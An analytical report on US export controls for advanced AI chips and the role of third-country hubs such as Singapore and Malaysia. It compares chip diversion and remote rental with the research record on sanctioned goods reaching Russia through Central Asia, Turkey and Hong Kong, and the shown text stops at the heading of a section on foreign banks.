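# Third-country hubs in AI chip controls: weak point or means of enforcement

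## AI chip controls, host countries and the comparison with Russia

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad rules in October 2022 and has revised them every year since. Exporters need a BIS licence to send the most powerful chips to China, and BIS normally refuses it.

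Factories in Taiwan make the chips, companies in Singapore receive the invoices, and data centres in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates run them. The Singaporean, Malaysian and Emirati governments did not write the US rules and are not their target. A country in that position is a third-country hub if restricted goods pass through it or are used there. It is also a host country if it has data centres containing restricted chips.

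Third-country hubs may undermine the controls, or the United States may be able to enlist them in enforcement. US officials have acted on both views. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States wanted his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). BIS took a harder line in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item to a user or place that its licence or the law does not allow. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export system.

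Gerald Mako's *The US-China AI Chip War* (Fulcrum, 2026) describes Southeast Asian host governments that seek data-centre investment from both US and Chinese firms. Mako thinks most of them are willing to police the chips but lack the means, because regulators often cannot find out who ultimately owns a company that buys or rents computing power.

### The chip supply path

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Its many small cores work in parallel, which suits the repetitive arithmetic of training and running AI models. US law measures a chip chiefly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's widely used H100.

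Buyers seldom handle single chips. A server builder mounts several in one machine, often eight, with ordinary processors, memory and network links. Liu, in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 eight-H100 servers through a broker in Malaysia for $120 million, or $400,000 a server. One liquid-cooled unit of Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems holds 72 GPUs. Operators can link hundreds of thousands of GPUs into what Nvidia calls "a single giant computer".

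Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. According to Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026), it buys wafers, memory and assembly from other companies, and its supply chain lies mainly in Asia. A chip on its way to a user typically goes through these hands:

| Stage | Who does the work | Where a third country comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Nowhere: the designer is American |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | The chip comes into being outside the United States |
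| Assembly and testing | Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet | Mostly in Asia |
| Server building | Brands such as Dell and Super Micro, and contract manufacturers | Finished servers may ship from one foreign country to another |
| Distribution | Distributors, system integrators, brokers | The buyer on the invoice may be in a hub that the goods never enter |
| Data centre | Cloud companies and other operators | The host country |
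| Tenant | Any firm that rents computing power | The tenant may be in China while the chip is not |

Nvidia sells much of its output to server makers, integrators and distributors, who resell it, so its accounts don't reliably show where chips end up. The hardware news site Wccftech quotes a quarterly filing in which Nvidia attributed 22% of one quarter's revenue to Singapore by billing address, but added that the products "are almost always shipped elsewhere". A large Singapore figure therefore does not prove smuggling. Sorting sales by the customer's headquarters is also misleading. Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-centre revenue from its Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

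### Diversion and rental

Chip controls can fail at a hub in two ways. In the first, a server containing the chips arrives under papers that name a local buyer, and someone sends it on to China. Early in 2025, Singapore police arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). The three had allegedly misled suppliers about who would use the Dell and Super Micro machines. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and when Fortune (2025) reported the case, Singapore's investigators did not yet know whether the servers had gone further.

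Chinese laboratories have a clear reason to want Nvidia's chips. CNAS points out that these perform better than the chips the laboratories can legally buy, are available in larger numbers, and have more mature software. By its count, only two of 22 notable AI models that Chinese developers had built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

Chinese firms can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. The chips stay in the host country, where the buyer declared them, and the firms use them over a network, which lawyers call remote access. Firms can also carry data abroad by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story. If the report is accurate,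 the engineers benefited from restricted chips without any of the chips entering China.

For years BIS did not treat renting out remote access to chips as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A customer who only logs in receives no hardware, code or controlled technology, so on this reading nothing has left the country. The November 2026 rule narrows the exemption for large Chinese tenants. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI), BIS said the rule was meant to stop firms from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The legality of earlier rentals is disputed. *BIS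 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls some of BIS's current claims about past deployments "contestable".

If chips have been diverted, an inspector who visits the declared data centre should find servers missing. If the servers have been rented out instead, they will all be in place, and only the operator's customer records can reveal who used them. Border controls help against diversion but not against rental. Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025, as Fulcrum describes it, covers the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance US chips, so it does not apply when a Chinese company rents servers in Johor and the chips stay there.

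### How US law reaches a chip abroad

An export licence is a government's permission for a transaction in controlled goods. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over three kinds of movement:

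- an export, from the United States to another country;
- a re-export, from one foreign country to another;
- an in-country transfer, from one holder to another inside a single foreign country.

That authority can cover transfers that foreign companies make within a single foreign country. In January 2026 a European company agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items to a foundry in China without the licence that US law required.

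BIS sometimes treats re-exports more strictly than exports. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications to send Nvidia's H200, an older-generation chip, from the United States to China case by case. If a company in a third country applies to send the same chip to the same Chinese buyer, BIS still applies a presumption of denial.

A firm also needs a licence for advanced chips, even for a data centre in Malaysia, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS lists these countries, which include China, as Country Group D:5. Nvidia's account of the October 2023 rules already includes this ownership test, so the 2026 BIS guidance, which Fulcrum presents as introducing the test, probably clarified or tightened an existing requirement.

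These controls depend largely on US law covering goods made and shipped outside the United States. A chip can go from a Taiwanese foundry to a server factory elsewhere in Asia and then to a data centre in Thailand without entering the United States. BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which puts foreign-made goods under US export law when US technology was used to make them. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American tools or software, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. The version for advanced computing applies to shipments to any country, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

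The Entity List names foreign parties, including people and companies, that may not receive controlled items without a licence. Violations can lead to large penalties. In July 2025, a leading US maker of chip-design software accepted a $95 million penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over exports to a listed Chinese organisation. But because the list identifies parties by name, they can try to avoid it by registering a company under a new name.

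All this gives the United States a claim over a chip anywhere in the world, but enforcing that claim is harder. A government may make rules for conduct abroad, but its officers may not search a warehouse, seize a server or arrest a suspect on foreign soil without the local government's consent. BIS can carry out an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that an item is where the buyer declared it and is being used as promised. ALX Solutions, a Californian company that US prosecutors accuse of routing chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, failed such a check in Singapore. The failed check gave investigators evidence but did not recover any chips.

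So in practice, the hub's authorities have the power to search and arrest. Singapore's police made the arrests in the server case, and Singapore then had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help in finding out where the servers had gone. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, attributes part of China's success in obtaining restricted chips to gaps between jurisdictions. US officials can still refuse future licences, add firms to the Entity List and prosecute anyone within reach of an American court. These measures are a much more serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year than to a shell company that exists for a single shipment.

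### The main US chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The thresholds have moved partly because Nvidia designed products to fit beneath them. According to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, the 2022 rule barred chips that exceeded limits on two measures at once, and Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed just under the threshold. A year later the US government barred any chip with too much computing power, and Nvidia released the H20. Over the same years the government extended the rules from China to other countries involved in the trade.

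- 7 October 2022: BIS released the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- July 2023: The US government told Nvidia that some A100 and H100 sales to other regions, including parts of the Middle East, needed a licence.
- 25 October 2023: BIS published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with tighter thresholds and licensing for more countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.
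- 2 October 2024: In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS offered advance approval to trusted data centres abroad.
- December 2024: BIS extended its reach over foreign-made goods in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*.
- 15 January 2025: BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced.
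- January 2025: BIS set out due-diligence procedures for advanced chips, aimed at foundries.
- April 2025: The US government required a licence for Nvidia's H20.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and issued guidance on the warning signs of diversion.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for H200-class exports from the United States to China.
- 19 November 2026: BIS began to require licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies and for chip sales to five more countries.

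### Why Russia is the usual comparison

The chip controls are recent and much of the trade around them is hidden, so analysts usually turn to Russia for a fuller record of how third countries respond to restrictions imposed by others. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners cut off exports of electronics, machinery and many other goods to Russia. Many countries did not join them, including Turkey, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and the United Arab Emirates, and restricted goods kept reaching Russia through some of these countries.

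The trade in restricted goods to Russia through third countries is unusually easy to study. It involved many goods, including those on the common high priority list, a shared Western list of the items, mostly electronics, that Russia needs most for weapons. It also ran through many countries with different laws and different ties to Moscow, so researchers can compare them. Customs data are public for much of the trade, which lets researchers compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, a method known as mirror statistics. Western governments have also spent several years trying to stop the trade through diplomacy, listings of individual companies and secondary sanctions, which penalize third-country firms or banks that deal with a sanctioned party.

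The comparison with Russia fits chip diversion much better than chip rental. A Russian missile factory needs physical components, which have to cross a border, whereas a Chinese AI developer can rent chips abroad and receive the results over the internet without going through customs. Many of the parts Russia sought were also cheap and came from dozens of manufacturers, while restricted AI chips come largely from one designer and sit in servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This should make the chips easier to track, but it also makes each successful diversion more profitable. The hubs face different pressures too. Fulcrum warns that a Southeast Asian government that aligns itself too closely with US controls could lose Chinese money for its digital infrastructure.

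The two trades overlap in at least one reported case. A pharmaceutical company in Mumbai sold Russian buyers more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s between April and August 2024, according to a Bloomberg analysis of trade data summarised in Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*. India had not joined the sanctions, and Nover found it unclear what the United States could do about the sale unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly taken part.

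## How sanctioned goods reached Russia through other countries

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after it invaded Ukraine, so economists reconstruct its imports mostly from other countries' customs records. The *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), which the Brussels think tank Bruegel still updates, combines data from 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russia's trade. Some researchers have also obtained Russian customs files through unofficial channels, but these are patchy after 2023.

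Direct Western exports of sanctioned goods to Russia collapsed in the spring of 2022, and shipments from other countries replaced part of the lost trade. Economists disagree about how large that part was, and about whether it consisted of Western goods re-exported through third countries or different goods from new suppliers. This distinction matters for enforcement because a hub that enforced Western controls could stop the re-export of a German machine but could not prevent a Russian factory from buying a Chinese machine instead.

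### Mirror statistics

Mirror statistics set the importer's customs record of a trade against the exporter's:

gap = (partner's recorded imports − freight and insurance) − exporter's recorded exports

Freight and insurance come off because exporters usually value goods without the cost of the journey, while importers include it.

Suppose Poland records $10 million of pump exports to Kyrgyzstan in a year. Kyrgyzstan records $4.4 million of pump imports from Poland, of which $0.4 million is freight and insurance. The gap is (4.4 − 0.4) − 10, or −$6 million: pumps worth $6 million left Poland for Kyrgyzstan and never entered the Kyrgyz records. They may have gone to Russia, but gaps also have innocent causes:

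- **Timing.** Each country records goods when they cross its own border, so a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in the next year's figures. Annual totals suffer less from this than monthly ones.
- **Re-exports.** If a dealer in Dubai buys a German machine and sells it to Kazakhstan, Germany may record an export to the UAE while Kazakhstan records an import from Germany.
- **Product codes.** Two customs offices may classify the same item differently. That creates a shortfall under one code and a surplus under another.
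- **Valuation.** Researchers often have to estimate freight and insurance, and the two sides may convert currencies or value the goods differently.

Most of these causes persist from year to year, so a sudden change in the gap is better evidence than its size. A large shortfall of imports is also useful evidence because it is unusual. Customs officers watch imports more closely than exports because they collect tax on them, and recorded imports usually run slightly above recorded exports. Researchers can apply the same subtraction to any goods and any pair of countries with published records, including servers shipped between Malaysia and China.

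The method fails where one side publishes no data. The UAE releases no product-level trade statistics, and as of April 2026 Kazakhstan's latest usable figures dated from February 2024, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly Kyiv School of Economics series on common high priority goods.

### The Eurasian roundabout

In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025), Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, economists from Oxford and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), examined the route through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three countries belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia and Belarus. The economists had set out their estimates in detail in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024).

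The data are monthly exports from January 2017 to December 2023, broken down by destination and six-digit product code. The codes come from the Harmonised System, which customs offices worldwide use to classify goods, and are detailed enough to separate men's cotton shirts from men's synthetic-fibre shirts. By December 2022, EU sanctions covered 2,182 codes wholly or in part, about two-fifths of the total.

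A simple rise in exports to Kazakhstan would prove little, since Kazakhstan might just have been growing. The authors therefore made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, and the countries of interest and the rest of the world. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(exports) = β × (after sanctions × product type × country group) + controls + error

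The statistical controls account for anything that affects all of a country's imports in a given month, such as a boom or a change in the exchange rate. They also account for worldwide changes in trade in each product and each country's usual demand for it. The coefficient β measures the extra change in imports of sanctioned goods, by Russia or by the three countries, after these adjustments. The design probably understates rerouting because many Western firms left Russia voluntarily, so some unsanctioned goods in the comparison group were also rerouted.

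EU and UK exports of sanctioned industrial goods to Russia fell by about 89% relative to unsanctioned goods, while luxury goods fell by only about 26% on the same measure. Exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose 25–45% more than exports of other goods. Those three countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their exports of other goods. Exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods had followed similar trends before the war. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

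Even so, the three countries replaced little of what Russia had lost. In March–December 2022–23, Western exports of sanctioned goods to them were about $5 billion above the 2017–21 level, after inflation. That increase was less than 10% of the fall in direct EU and UK exports of such goods to Russia.

Products varied widely around the average. For more than 450 product codes, the extra exports to the three countries equalled over half of the direct trade lost. Exports of cars with large engines to the three countries rose from almost nothing to $274 million, nearly half of the $606 million fall in direct sales to Russia. For portable computers, the extra exports exceeded the loss. AI servers are more like portable computers than like the average sanctioned good because they pack a high value into a small shipment, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to what a determined buyer could obtain.

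The trade was also far more important to the intermediaries than to Russia. The extra Western exports were equivalent to 8–11% of annual GDP in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in 2022. Including additional Chinese and Turkish goods raises the figure for Kyrgyzstan to as much as 90%. Trade on this scale gives a government a strong reason not to inspect shipments closely.

Banks seem to have hindered the rerouting of sanctioned goods. Importers of some goods usually pay with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller, and the banks on both sides must check their customers before issuing or confirming one. Chupilkin and colleagues found a much smaller extra rise in exports to the three countries for goods usually paid for this way.

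*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) first put the replaced share below 10%. It used trade data only to the end of 2022, and its main estimates pooled all types of sanctioned goods. It found an extra fall of around 80% in exports to Russia and an extra rise of 30% in exports to the three countries. About 230 product codes had a replacement rate above 50%, roughly half the number in the later version. The paper also noted that the replaced share was rising. The later version barely changed the main conclusion, and its biggest revision concerned goods that disappeared in transit. Another year of data showed that the extra exports of sanctioned goods began to shrink in March 2023 but remained substantial at the end of that year.

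### Goods lost in transit

Much of Europe's overland trade with Central Asia crosses Russia. A truck can leave Germany with papers that name a buyer in Kyrgyzstan, then unload in Russia instead. German customs records an export that never appears in Kyrgyz import records. The fraud is cheap because nobody has to haul the goods to Central Asia and back.

Between 2017 and 2021, recorded imports by Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from Europe roughly matched Europe's recorded exports to them. The ratio of imports to exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points in 2022 and fell further in 2023. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate the missing trade at more than $2 billion in each of those two years. In the 2025 version of their paper, the missing goods account for around half of the additional EU and UK exports to the three countries. For engine parts sent to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, recorded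 imports fell from 95% of recorded exports in 2021 to 17% in 2022.

The 2023 analysis had detailed records only for Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, which showed $0.8 billion of sanctioned goods missing. Another $2 billion for Kazakhstan was inferred from its total trade with Europe. The later work follows all three countries product by product, which makes the finding much firmer.

Innocent causes do not explain this gap well. Annual figures limit the effect of late arrivals, and neither freight costs nor classification habits changed suddenly in 2022. The import shortfall was also about 30% larger for sanctioned industrial goods than for unsanctioned goods, and 18% larger for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The same test showed no significant increase in missing goods in EU trade with India, which shares no border with the customs union.

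In other neutral countries that border the customs union, the relative fall in recorded imports was about 6%, compared with about 60% in the three members. The paper suggests this is probably because border officers record whether goods bound for a non-member leave the union. Goods bound for Kyrgyzstan cross no such border after they enter Russia.

The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods in June. Missing trade in dual-use goods then declined relative to other goods but did not stop. A complete ban on transit would penalise honest importers in landlocked countries, which have few other overland routes to Europe.

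### The customs union and false product codes

Goods that do arrive in Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan can continue to Russia with minimal checks, much as goods move between France and Germany. The union's members set up this arrangement years before the 2022 controls, not to evade sanctions. The Kazakh-Russian border has no routine customs inspection where a Kazakh official could stop a shipment of microchips. Records of trade inside the union are also incomplete, so the last leg of the journey is the hardest to measure.

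An exporter can ship sanctioned goods directly to Russia by declaring them as a different product. EU sanctions cover industrial x-ray machines but not dental ones, and the two have neighbouring product codes. Javorcik (2023) suspected that some exporters were exploiting such pairs, and pointed to a substantial rise in European exports to Central Asia of pumps and compressors, only some of which were under sanctions.

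To test for false declarations, the roundabout study looked at 1,379 product codes that sanctions did not cover but that sat beside sanctioned ones in the classification. European firms became more likely to export these similar goods to the three countries. This could reflect false declarations, but it could also be genuine trade, because Western firms had also cut their direct sales of similar goods to Russia. The 2024 analysis found no indication that misclassification mattered much in aggregate, although its conclusion still mentions "probable misclassification". The 2025 version describes only two methods of evasion, intermediaries and goods lost in transit. The test cannot detect a false description that stays within one six-digit code or moves the goods to a distant part of the classification.

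Exporters could also lower the declared price. Sanctions on luxury clothing, for instance, typically start at €300 an item. The average value of luxury goods that the EU exported to Russia fell by around 30% relative to expectations. Some sellers presumably switched to cheaper products, which is legal, and others may have written a false price on the invoice.

### How much of the lost trade came back

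The EBRD's 2023 summary of the first version of its roundabout study, Usov's *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*, described evasion through the region as limited in scale. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* (2024) was much more alarming.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, tracked exports from Germany, Italy and five other advanced economies to Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Georgia and Armenia. Exports jumped immediately after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, led by Germany and Italy, and Brookings thought local demand could not explain a jump that large. Czech and Hungarian exports to Kyrgyzstan also surged, but Kyrgyz records showed no matching imports. Sales to the four countries were a "rounding error" in total German and Italian exports, so Brookings argued that a ban would cost either country very little.

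Brookings estimated that transshipments through the region had offset at least half of the fall in direct Western exports to Russia. The roundabout study put the share at under a tenth, but it counted only sanctioned goods from Europe and, in some calculations, the United States. Brookings counted all goods from nearly every exporting country, including China and Turkey. It also used total trade by value and attributed the boom to Russia. Its estimate may therefore include a Chinese truck that a Kazakh dealer sells to a Russian builder, even though that sale is not evidence that a Western export control failed.

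Neither calculation includes Western goods sold through Hong Kong or Dubai. Many Western-branded products come from Chinese factories and never enter a country that imposed sanctions, so comparing European exports with Kazakh imports misses them. It would also miss an Nvidia server assembled in Asia. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian import transactions that record each product's trademark and the seller's country. Before the war, traders in neutral countries sold almost none of Russia's Western-branded imports, but by mid-2023 their share had reached nearly 40%. Almost a quarter of Russia's imports of sanctioned Western-branded goods arrived by a combination of product, brand and exporting country that had not appeared in the records before.

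*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compares Russia's sanctioned and unsanctioned imports up to December 2023, using customs data that list both the country that shipped the goods and the country that made them. Imports of a sanctioned product from countries that had banned its export fell by 55%. Total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%, so other routes and suppliers offset about half of the loss.

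| Source | Trade counted | Share of lost trade replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues, *The Eurasian Roundabout* | Sanctioned European goods through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan | Under 10% |
| Chupilkin and colleagues, *Decision to leave* | Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods sold by traders in neutral countries outside the customs union | About 20% |
| Brookings | All goods from all exporters through Central Asia and the Caucasus | At least 50% |
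| Egorov and colleagues | Sanctioned products from any country by any route | About 50% |

The estimate by Egorov and colleagues is the best guide to the overall effect of the sanctions, because it is based on what entered Russia rather than what left Europe. It is also consistent with the lower figures, each of which covers only some of the routes. Half of the loss remained, and it reduced revenue by 14% at Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports before the war.

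Studies disagree about what replaced the lost goods. Egorov and colleagues found that Russia's imports of sanctioned products from friendly countries rose by nearly 150%, and that goods originally made in sanctioning countries accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Using data up to 2024, Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ito attributes most of the replacement trade to new suppliers in China, India and Turkey, because a 1% rise in a country's imports of a product from the EU typically went with a rise of only 0.02–0.03% in its exports of that product to Russia.

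Ito's figures end a year later, but they do not identify where a product was made. Ito acknowledges that six-digit statistics cannot fully separate re-exports from local products. A Western-branded router made in China, for example, appears in such data as a Chinese router. For 2022 and 2023, the Russian records are better evidence, and they indicate rerouting. Ito's estimates are also several times higher for common high priority goods in India and Turkey, at about 0.09% and 0.08%, which suggests that intermediaries mattered more for the goods the Russian military wanted most.

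*Dodging Trade Sanctions* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) tried to separate evasion from ordinary adjustment. When Russia loses its German suppliers, every other country should sell it more, without any wrongdoing. The study compared Russia's friends, such as Armenia, China and Turkey, with neutral countries that were equally free to trade. After the war began, the friends became 20 percentage points more likely than the neutral countries to export a given military good to Russia. Western countries also became about 4 points more likely to export these goods to Russia's friends. Increases in both stages of this trade are hard to explain without evasion. In the few countries that report re-exports separately (Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan), the effect fell from 13.5 points in 2022 to 1.7 in 2023. This suggests that tighter enforcement worked there, but these are small economies.

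### The routes in 2025 and 2026

Before the invasion, China supplied 25–30% of Russia's imports of common high priority goods. Its share is now about 75%, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), the July edition of the Kyiv series. Russia's total imports of these goods were down by more than half for an extended period and remain below their pre-war level. Overall trade between China and Russia shrank in 2025 but grew by over 20% in the first half of 2026, when Chinese exports reached $61 billion, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026).

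Hong Kong matters most for microelectronics. Unlike mainland China, it replaced much of the Western trade in processors and other integrated circuits after 2022. Risinger and Hilgenstock take this as a sign that the chips may still be Western products shipped by a new route. *Russia is shifting its foreign trade massively towards China*, from the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies (wiiw), cites estimates that Russia's defence industry obtained 80–90% of its chips and electronic components through China and Hong Kong over three years.

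It is less clear whether Russia got all the chips it needed. For integrated circuits, Risinger and colleagues found that Hong Kong's monthly sales hardly made up for the lost Dutch supplies alone. But Egorov and colleagues reported in the June 2025 version of *Trade Sanctions* that sanctions had not reduced imports of the critical components that Ukrainian intelligence finds in Russian weapons. The Kyiv series relies on what exporters report, which understates the trade, so the Russian import records are probably more accurate for weapons parts.

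Turkey's exports to Russia recovered within months of the invasion and then passed their pre-war level, with the largest gains in sanctioned industrial and dual-use goods. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2025) describes a shift toward payment in advance and invoices in lira instead of dollars. Turkish affiliates of Western multinationals responded less than local firms, if at all, and gave up an estimated $230 million of revenue a year. They were under the same Turkish law as the local firms but had more to lose in the West.

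The Kyiv researchers estimated earlier that the UAE supplied about 5% of Russia's common high priority imports in 2023, which is the best available figure for the country.

Some routes have opened and closed quickly. Indian exports of electronic components and similar goods to Russia were typically worth $1–10 million a month in 2023. They reached $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September after a US warning to Indian banks. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at $20 million in the same August, then dropped below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's exports of high priority goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which Risinger and colleagues had Thai figures. Malaysia and Thailand, two of the Southeast Asian countries that BIS now considers risky for AI chips, have therefore also recently served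 as channels to Russia.

Rerouting through Central Asia and the Caucasus has become less important but continues. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) already judged the region's share to be moderate, despite dramatic growth. The July 2026 Kyiv edition finds little evidence of large-scale diversion of high priority goods through the customs union. The main exception is network equipment, which comes largely from Sweden, the United States and Latvia and goes mostly to Kazakhstan.

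A study by the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a Washington group, found a significant increase in shipments of priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia in 2025, according to Odessa Journal. IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes the finding more cautiously, as an increase in "some" of these goods. Traffic through Armenia seems to have fallen. Caspian Post's *How Russia Uses the South Caucasus to Circumvent Sanctions* reports that it almost stopped in 2025 as the Armenian government drew closer to the United States, while Georgia remained a major transit corridor.

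Dollar figures can exaggerate all these flows because intermediaries and new suppliers charge more. Russian imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% in value while the number of units fell by 13%, according to The Moscow Times' *China hikes prices on dual-use goods exports to Russia* (2025). Brookings treated price increases as a minor issue, but that is hard to defend for military goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for high priority goods, a premium of about 300%. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. The estimates depend heavily on method, and part of the Chinese premium may reflect better products, since Russia already paid more than others in 2021.

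### Final users and intent

Most of these statistics contain no names. A six-digit code may also cover both banned and permitted goods. The EU sanctioned champagne but not prosecco, for example, and both fall under the code for sparkling wine. Some contracts signed before the war also remained legal for months. A shipment recorded under a code that includes sanctioned goods may therefore have been legal.

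Russian transaction records list the importing company, but that company may be a trader that sells to a hospital, a car factory or a missile plant. Legitimate trade is a further problem in Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE, which import so many Western electronics for themselves and their other customers that the Kyiv researchers consider it unrealistic to separate out the goods that go on to Russia.

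Trade records are even weaker evidence of intent. Brookings describes the missing exports to Kyrgyzstan as "false invoicing", which implies that the European seller lied. That may be true, but the customs entries would look the same if a freight company had diverted the truck or the Kyrgyz buyer had deceived everyone else in the chain. Chupilkin and colleagues are more careful, noting that intermediaries may have re-exported goods without the Western exporter's knowledge. Their figures also miss smuggling that leaves no paperwork on either side.

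Investigators can sometimes establish the final use by other means. Ukrainian authorities regularly recover Western components from Russian weapons, which proves that the parts reached the military. But investigators cannot tell from a recovered chip which countries it passed through or whether it arrived before the controls began.

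## What secondary sanctions did to the countries in between

Western officials could not search a warehouse in Bishkek or Dubai, so they pressed people who could stop the trade there. They began with governments, moved on to individual traders and, from December 2023, threatened foreign banks. The United States could cut a foreign bank off from the dollar. The European Union mostly forbade its own companies to deal with the firms, banks or countries it named, a measure that hurt only targets that needed European goods or customers.

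### Diplomacy and the common high priority list

EU sanctions soon covered far too many product codes for a small customs office to monitor, so the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan drew up the common high priority list. By early 2024 it had 50 codes, arranged in tiers with integrated circuits at the top. A government that wanted good relations with both Russia and the sanctioning countries could block these goods and continue the rest of its trade with Russia.

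The European Commission monitors trade in the listed goods, and an EU special envoy approaches governments whose trade figures look suspicious (*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506*, 2026). At first, a government that ignored the envoy faced no penalty. *A game of cat and mouse*, by the Warsaw research centre OSW, concludes that governments that had not joined the sanctions typically acted against evasion only when the sanctioning states pressed them.

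The EU continued its diplomacy after it turned to harsher measures. On 9 June 2026, EU officials held a full-day seminar in Bishkek for Kyrgyz companies, banks, logistics operators and virtual-asset businesses, according to Bland (2026), in *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan's Russia Trade Under Scrutiny*. Less than seven weeks earlier, the EU had banned some exports to Kyrgyzstan as a whole.

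### Listing traders one by one

Governments can also target individual firms. The United States can put a trader on the Entity List or freeze its assets, and the EU has similar measures. In April 2026 the EU barred European exporters from supplying dual-use and other sensitive technology to 60 more firms and other bodies. Some of these were in mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to the law firm Kinstellar.

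In July the EU also listed two companies from Kazakhstan and three from Kyrgyzstan (Ismailov, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, 2026). In October it listed another three people and nine entities, some for bringing sanctioned goods into Russia and others for evasion in energy and finance (Council of the EU, *Closing loopholes*, 2026). In September 2024 OSW judged that the EU had listed far fewer third-country firms than the United States.

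Listed traders can re-register under new names, as the Council of the EU recognised when it dealt with cryptocurrency firms. It had listed the Russian exchange Garantex in February 2025, and Garantex's business moved to other Russian entities. The Council reasoned that further individual listings were "likely to result in the setting-up of new ones", so it banned dealings with every crypto provider established in Russia. The same reasoning applies to shell companies that buy microchips, although a replacement firm must still find a supplier and a bank willing to deal with it.

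### The US order against foreign banks

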